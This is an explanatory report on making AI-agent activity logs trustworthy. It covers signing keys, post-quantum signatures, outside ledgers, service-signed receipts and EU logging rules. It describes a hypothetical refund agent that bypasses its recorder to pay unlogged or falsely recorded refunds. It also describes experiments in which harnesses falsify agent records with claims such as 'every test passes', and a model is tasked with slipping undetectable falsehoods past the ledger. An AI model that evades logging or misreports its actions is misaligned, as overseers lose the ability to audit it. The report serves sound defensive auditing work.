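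In May 2020 the certificate authority DigiCert had to decide what to do after an attacker might have copied the signing key for CT2, one of its Certificate Transparency logs. CT2 used the key to sign a timestamp for each website certificate it received, as a promise to add the certificate to the log.

Rowley (2020) announced the incident for DigiCert on 3 May in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. The attacker had used a flaw in Salt, the software that managed the log's servers. The flaw let anyone who could reach Salt's central server give it commands without logging in, and that server was open to the public internet. The attacker could have used such commands to retrieve the signing key. Rowley doubted that this had happened, because the attacker had made their presence obvious and was running other services on the machines. But DigiCert had no proof either way, so it treated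 the key as stolen.

Rowley first said that every timestamp after 7 p.m. on 2 May, the time of the break-in, was suspect. He later moved the cut-off back to about 5 p.m., the time of the last tree head that DigiCert knew to be good. A tree head is the log's signed checkpoint, and entries added after this one were not in any tree signed before the compromise. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) gave the same cut-off and advised certificate authorities to replace later timestamps with ones from another log.

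Chrome was more lenient. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) announced that Chrome would still count timestamps already embedded in certificates if they were dated before 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May, when CT2 stopped accepting entries. That cutoff was almost a day after the break-in. Each certificate also needed a timestamp from another log in good standing. Rejecting CT2 entirely would have made millions of certificates fail.

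When a reader asked about the missing day, O'Brien replied that the cut-off had nothing to do with when someone might have misused the key, and that 2, 4 or 19 May would have protected users equally well. Chrome's rule used the date in CT2's own timestamp, which a thief could have set to any day in April. Users were protected because the thief would still have needed a second log to accept the certificate.

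An audit log with a single signer lacks this second safeguard, so the refund company should do as DigiCert did and cut off trust at the last good checkpoint. To be as lenient as Chrome, it would need a second, independent party to sign every record.

### A quantum computer as a late thief

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate an Ed25519 private key from its public key. For an old audit log, this would have the same effect as the theft of every signing key. Destroying the hourly private keys would not prevent it, because they could be recalculated from the public keys in the log. In 2045, someone with such a computer could recover the key from 15:08 on 5 October 2026 and sign a forged replacement for record 3.

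Such computers are still in development (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). Attackers can already collect encrypted messages to read once one exists. But they can't use a future computer to deceive an auditor today, so the risk of forged signatures is to logs that people will still consult after such a computer exists.

Hashes should survive much better. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST expects its approved symmetric methods to remain adequate if they offer at least 128 bits of classical security. This group includes hash functions such as SHA-256. An auditor who kept the head hash from 2026 can therefore still detect a forged record 3 in 2045, even though the forger can sign it perfectly.

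NIST published the final version of its transition plan, IR 8547, on 27 October 2026. Cybersecurity360's *Crittografia post-quantistica, il NIST fissa le scadenze per la migrazione* (2026) lists EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, among the affected schemes, along with RSA and ECDSA. The dates are:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates these schemes; organisations may use them but accept the risk |
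| 31 December 2031 | The most sensitive US federal systems must use quantum-resistant signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows these schemes for new signatures under its standards |

The plan doesn't bind most private companies, but their suppliers and government customers will probably follow it. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* says quantum computers seem to be coming sooner than expected, and sets 2029 as the company's target for a complete change.

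### ML-DSA and the Asqav project

ML-DSA is a signature scheme that NIST standardised in 2024 as FIPS 204. It relies on problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently even with a quantum computer. It comes in three strengths, all with much larger signatures than Ed25519. The last column gives the signatures for the busy agent's 175,200 records a year:

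| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Signatures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 11 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 424 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 580 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 811 MB |

These sizes are manageable for one agent, but a company with a thousand busy agents would need hundreds of gigabytes a year. Speed is less of a concern. In Cloudflare's comparison, Ed25519 signs almost seven times as fast as ML-DSA-44 but takes 1.3 times as long to verify. Smaller quantum-resistant signatures are in development, including the 666-byte FN-DSA-512, but Cloudflare advises against waiting for new schemes.

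Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes an open-source Python package that signs every agent action with ML-DSA-65, links the records in a hash chain and adds an RFC 3161 timestamp. The package works with five agent frameworks, including LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

João André Gomes Marques says verification fails if someone tampers with an entry or tries to omit one. It does fail when someone deletes entries from the middle of the chain, but not when someone deletes the newest entries or when an action never reached the package.

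Someone who copies an ML-DSA private key can backdate a record just as easily as someone who copies an Ed25519 key. The outside timestamp is the better defence against this, but it depends on the timestamp authority's own signature. If the authority signs with RSA or ECDSA, a future quantum computer could forge the timestamp even though the record's ML-DSA signature is still secure.

Asqav can also sign records offline and queue them for upload. Until someone outside has seen a queued record, the only evidence of its date is the local machine's clock, so a thief who takes the key during an outage can rewrite the queue. The operator should treat the upload time as the earliest reliable date for these records.

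In a new log, the refund company could keep Ed25519 for records and add an ML-DSA-44 signature only to each hourly checkpoint. These signatures would take up about 21 megabytes a year. The checkpoint's hash covers all earlier records, so even if an intruder used a quantum computer to forge a record's signature, the forged record would not match the checkpoint. Each record would rely on Ed25519 alone for at most an hour, until the next checkpoint.

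### Giving old logs a new timestamp

Existing Ed25519 logs need no new signature on each record. The company can have an outsider confirm that the complete log existed while Ed25519 was still secure:

1. Collect the records, their signatures, the public keys with their certificates or handovers, and any old checkpoints and timestamps.
2. Check all of them, since a new timestamp would preserve an error just as faithfully.
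3. Hash everything into one Merkle tree.
4. Send the root to a timestamping authority or witness that signs with ML-DSA, and keep the signed answer with the log and with the auditor.

A reader in 2045 would first verify the ML-DSA timestamp, then use an inclusion proof to confirm that the tree contains record 3 and its Ed25519 signature, and then check that signature. If the timestamp is from 2027, a forger in 2045 cannot add a $40 version of record 3 to the tree.

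The company's own new signature would be much weaker evidence. Re-signing the log with ML-DSA in 2030 would show only that the company presented these records in 2030, and the company could have altered them before signing. The old checkpoints and timestamps limit what it could have altered, so they belong in the tree.

The timestamp has to exist before anyone can break Ed25519, and an organisation that builds the first machine able to do so may keep it secret. Waiting until 2035 would therefore add risk, and it would save little because one timestamp can cover years of records. The company will have to repeat the procedure before ML-DSA or the hash function becomes weak. If the hash function is the problem, the company will have to hash the original data again with a stronger one.

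## What valid signatures cannot show: missing and false records

Signatures, links and checkpoints protect a record only once it reaches the signer, so even a freshly timestamped log may have been false or incomplete from the start. If the refund agent bypasses the recorder and pays a refund with its own script, the signer receives no record of it, and the three records from 5 October still pass every check.

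Auditors of company accounts test for completeness and also for occurrence, meaning that the recorded events took place. A log can have perfect integrity and fail both tests:

| What is wrong with the log | Signatures, links and checkpoints | Where the problem shows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed a record after the checkpoint | Fail | In the log |
| A record gave the wrong amount when it was signed | Pass | In the payment provider's records |
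| The log describes a refund that never took place | Pass | In the payment provider's records |
| The agent paid a refund that nobody recorded | Pass | In the payment provider's records |

Stronger sealing, such as signing in an attested enclave, does not change the last three rows. Agent Flight Recorder acknowledges that its blockchain checkpoints do not ensure completeness.

### Valid hash chains over false records

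Dai and colleagues tested what happens when the harness itself falsifies its record. They added a hash chain to the run records that aider, a coding harness, keeps, and then altered aider's code. In 14 runs, the altered harness never saved the model's first reply. In another 14, it ended the record with a paragraph the model had not written, which contained the claim "I re-ran the failing test and the whole suite; every test passes."

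The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider falsified each record before hashing it. An Ed25519 signature added at the same point would also have been valid. None of the sixteen audited frameworks has a log that outsiders can check. The easiest improvement is to have the harness chain or sign its own log, but that would not have exposed any of the 28 false records.

### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

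Records can also lose content when nobody is trying to falsify them. For example, when SWE-agent rejects a reply with several tool calls, it leaves the reply out of the record. Dai and colleagues compared SWE-agent's records with a separate log of the traffic between the harness and the model. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the records, affecting 19 of the runs.

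SWE-agent refused 35 of the missing calls, of which 21 came in replies with several calls and 14 included an argument it does not accept. The other two missing calls are unexplained. The refused calls presumably never ran, so the records are mostly missing attempts rather than actions. Attempts can still matter to an investigator. If a refund agent requested three $4,000 refunds in one reply and its harness rejected the reply in the same way, the log would not show that the agent had tried to issue them.

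The number of gaps also depends on the model. By a stricter count, 4 of SWE-agent's 28 records would mislead a reader when it ran Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 12 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 for GPT-5.5. An operator that switches models can therefore make its log less complete without changing any logging code. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

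### Whether careful reading helps

An auditor might hope to notice a false entry by reading the log closely. The same study tested this by removing, changing or adding one passage in each of 115 records. Three language models and a panel of twenty people then judged whether someone had altered each copy:

| Reader | Altered copies judged altered | Clean copies judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
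| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not reliably identify the altered version when shown both side by side. These rates therefore apply to careful forgeries, and readers would probably catch more of the clumsy ones.

Missing replies were even harder to notice. When the researchers asked the two models directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude rejected all 14 records with the invented paragraph. DeepSeek rejected 11 of those, the same number as for honest records, so its verdicts did not distinguish the two.

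The models were much better at diagnosing what had gone wrong in the agent's task, and named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words. A confident and correct diagnosis from a model is therefore poor evidence that the log is reliable.

### Three verdicts on a claim about refunds

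Suppose the refund company claims that an employee approved every refund its agent paid in October. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, nobody can check such a claim until the parties settle the policy, the period and actions it covers, the records that will decide it and who writes them, and the decision rule. The refund company could specify:

- **Policy:** version 2 of the refund rules, under which an employee approves each refund beforehand, by order number and amount
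- **Scope:** every refund the agent paid from 1 to 31 October
- **Records:** the agent's signed log, the finance department's approval log and the payment provider's statement
- **Decision rule:** one of the following three verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| CONTRADICTED | The records establish at least one violation | The agent paid $4,000 on order 1182, and a complete approval log contains only a $40 approval for that order |
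| SUPPORTED | Independent evidence shows that the records cover every action, and every action complied | The provider's statement covers every refund the agent could have paid, and each has a matching approval |
| UNDECIDABLE | Neither of the above | The auditor has only the agent's signed log |

The $4,000 refund contradicts the October claim even if the company can account for every other refund that month. If the finance department had lost its approval log for that afternoon, the verdict on that refund would be UNDECIDABLE, because an employee might have approved it. The auditor should then report the lost log as a separate failure.

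### Why the company's own log cannot support the claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of a party's own entries can never justify SUPPORTED. The proof compares two possible histories, which for refunds might look like this:

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds the agent paid | $40 on order 1182, approved | The same, plus $900 on order 1207, not approved |
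| Refunds in the company's signed log | $40 on order 1182 | $40 on order 1182 |
| Checkpoint the auditor holds | 7d08… | 7d08… |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

An auditor who has only the log and the checkpoint sees the same evidence in both histories and must give the same verdict in each. SUPPORTED would be wrong in history B and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in history A, so the verdict must be UNDECIDABLE. More witnesses for the checkpoint would not help, because they would all confirm the same log, which lacks the $900 refund.

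The proof relies on simplifying assumptions. One is that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions but never records one it did not take. The others are that independent writers record accurately, that the audited party cannot influence them, and that an approval under an employee's account came from that employee.

These premises exclude cases that could easily arise with refunds. An agent that pays $4,000 and records $40 has recorded an action it did not take. Someone at the payment provider might help hide a refund, or a thief might approve one with an employee's password.

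Allowing for invented records would not make the company's log stronger evidence in its favor, because it only adds more histories that could have produced the same entries. It would weaken some evidence against the company, though. If the log were the only evidence of an unapproved refund, the auditor could no longer be certain that the refund was paid. This matters less in practice because few companies would invent evidence against themselves.

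The paper's result also concerns certainty. It doesn't consider that auditors of accounts usually work from samples and accept some risk of error. A signed log from a well-designed gateway can reasonably make an auditor more confident that nothing is missing, though it cannot prove it. The paper's worked example is invented, and nobody has yet tested the method on real claims.

### Comparing two logs in both directions

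The way out of UNDECIDABLE is a second writer, someone outside the audited party who keeps a separate record of the same actions. For refunds, the payment provider already does this. The auditor can reconcile the company's signed log with the provider's statement, which means matching the entries one by one:

| Payment | Company's signed log | Provider's statement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
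| A | $40 | $40 | The records agree |
| B | $40 | $4,000 | The log contains a false amount |
| C | No entry | $900 | Nobody recorded the refund |
| D | $60 | No entry | The payment failed, has not settled or never existed |

The auditor has to compare the log and the statement in both directions. Looking for each logged refund on the statement reveals the problems with B and D. The auditor can find C, the refund missing from the log, only by starting from the statement.

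The log and the statement need a shared payment identifier, or the auditor could confuse two $40 refunds from the same day. Each line on the statement must also match only one entry in the log. Otherwise the company could log the same payment twice, and both entries would appear genuine. A refund paid just before midnight may not appear until the next day's statement, so unmatched entries are worth checking again a few days later.

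If employees issue refunds through the same provider account as the agent, the statement does not show whether the agent or an employee made payment C, for $900. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes the same problem with an email account that people and an agent share, and gives the unexplained email the verdict UNDECIDABLE. The company should give the agent its own login at the provider, and the auditor should get the statement directly from the provider so that the company cannot edit it first.

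### How well an outside ledger works

A coding agent has no payment provider to keep a second record, so Dai and colleagues built a ledger that keeps one. It records activity at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply, while other software logs the processes that start and the files that change. The ledger's rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest row.

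A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. A passage that appears only in the ledger suggests an omission from the record, and one that appears only in the record suggests that text was invented or changed. In the 28 runs where aider's own hash chain had verified, this comparison detected every false record.

The researchers then tried it on records it had not seen before, one at a time:

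| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records from DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions, 37 with those named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exemptions cover text that a harness legitimately adds, such as an error message. In the held-out test, the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading the records, so the result of only one false alarm makes the comparison look more accurate than it is. The 84-record test is more convincing because they committed all the rules and exemptions before any of the runs. The comparison reported missing content in 15 of those records. All 15 came from SWE-agent, and their tool calls really were missing, so these reports were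 not false alarms.

The 52 in the last row depends on a step the researchers had not planned. Their planned scoring script could not read one harness's database exports properly and found only 3 of 8 omissions. After they decoded the exports, it found all 8. Without that step, the total would be 47 of 56.

### How someone might deceive the ledger

To test the comparison against a deliberate attacker, Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules and the ledger and asked it to add one undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but the 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record all succeeded. The program checked only that the ledger contained the sentence, so one ledger entry could match two entries in the record. A repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records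 from one harness.

A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers altered the harness to report a failed test to the model as passed. The ledger's record of the traffic between harness and model then contained the false result. But the ledger also recorded each process's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit codes revealed the false report in all 11 runs where the test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

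Exit codes reveal much less about what a program printed. The last tool output in a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger lacks its text. The test missed two of 66 alterations, and one of those two changed FAILED to PASSED in such an output. The comparison also ignores the prompts that a harness writes, so an attacker who knew this could put a false statement in one.

The ledger is reliable only if the operator is honest, because whoever owns the database can rewrite it. If the model provider stores its own copies of the calls, an auditor can check the ledger against them. For the 84 runs, the researchers retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the provider, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. An auditor who distrusts the operator would have to get the copies directly from the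 provider.

The study covered five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, with one operator. It doesn't show how well the method would work for an agent that runs for days or acts mainly through outside services. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call, so speed should not be a problem. For a refund agent, the ledger would show that the model requested a $4,000 refund, but the payment provider's records would still be better evidence of whether the money moved.

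### Receipts signed by the service

An ordinary statement from the provider may be a file that anyone can edit. In Sello, the protocol from *Notarized Agents* in which the called service signs the record, the provider would give the agent's owner a signed receipt for each refund. When the agent asks for a refund, the provider:

1. checks the agent's authorization token, a signed credential that also contains the owner's public encryption key
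2. pays or refuses the refund
3. writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response
4. encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key
5. signs the encrypted receipt with the provider's own Ed25519 key
6. submits it to a transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof

The agent cannot substitute another encryption key in step 1, because that would break the signature on the token. To read the receipts later, the owner:

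1. hashes the token and asks each log for receipts that carry this hash
2. checks that each receipt names the log it came from, and verifies the inclusion proof
3. looks up the provider's public key and checks the signature
4. decrypts the receipt

The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so it doesn't directly show that the refund was $4,000. To check the amount, the owner needs a copy of the request to compare with the hash, unless the provider includes the amount in an optional field. The provider should do this for refunds.

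In tests on an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt was 467 bytes. These times exclude network delay because the test used a simulated log inside the same program. A service could avoid a delay by answering the agent before submitting the receipt, but a crash between the two steps could lose the receipt.

### What Sello's receipts leave out

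Only services issue receipts, so an agent that deletes local files leaves the same empty log as an agent that does nothing. *Notarized Agents* suggests having selected services send regular signed messages so that a gap would be noticeable. The protocol does not yet include these messages, and the operator might block them too.

A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. If the real action would have involved several services, the owner can look for receipts from the others, but a refund may involve only the payment provider. The owner also has to trust the list that links public keys to services. That list is currently a signed file, which is a temporary solution.

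A set of genuine receipts may be incomplete. If a log holds twenty matching receipts and its operator returns only ten, all ten will pass every check. The owner can download the whole log and search it, or ask services to publish receipts in several logs so that one dishonest log operator cannot hide them.

Sello's design also assumes that the owner wants to know what the agent did. The refund company is both owner and operator, and its auditor may distrust it. The token's hash is not encrypted, so an auditor who knows the hash can count the receipts but not read them. But the company could give the agent a second token and never mention it. A statement that covers the agent's whole account at the provider is therefore a better test of completeness.

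The largest practical obstacle is adoption. According to the paper, no services use Sello in 2026, and they have no reason to start without a legal requirement or commercial pressure. Until they do, the refund company's auditor can rely on statements obtained directly from the payment provider.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by its provider and the organisations that use it. For remote biometric identification systems, the logs must also include, among other things, the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

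Article 12 does not mention signatures, hash chains or any other protection against tampering. It also does not specify who writes the log or whether anyone outside the company must keep a copy. A plain text file that the operator can edit might therefore satisfy its wording, although the Act's separate cybersecurity rules could require some protection.

A developer of Asqav, the signing package described earlier, acknowledges this gap in Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. The article says the Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, and argues that logs have no value as evidence if someone could have altered them unnoticed. That goes too far, since Hugging Face reconstructed most of the July attack from such logs. A signed chain that omitted the events that showed a risk would not serve the purpose of Article 12, though the developer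 expects any system with an outside key and a chain of signed receipts to satisfy it.

Technical standards may eventually settle some of these questions. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, in September 2026 the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 was in final draft and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

The delay in preparing standards was one reason for postponing the rules. Article 12 would have applied to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, set new dates:

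| High-risk system | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

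These rules are unlikely to give the refund agent's auditor a second record. The company can provide one by agreeing in its contract with the auditor that the payment provider will send its statements directly to the auditor.
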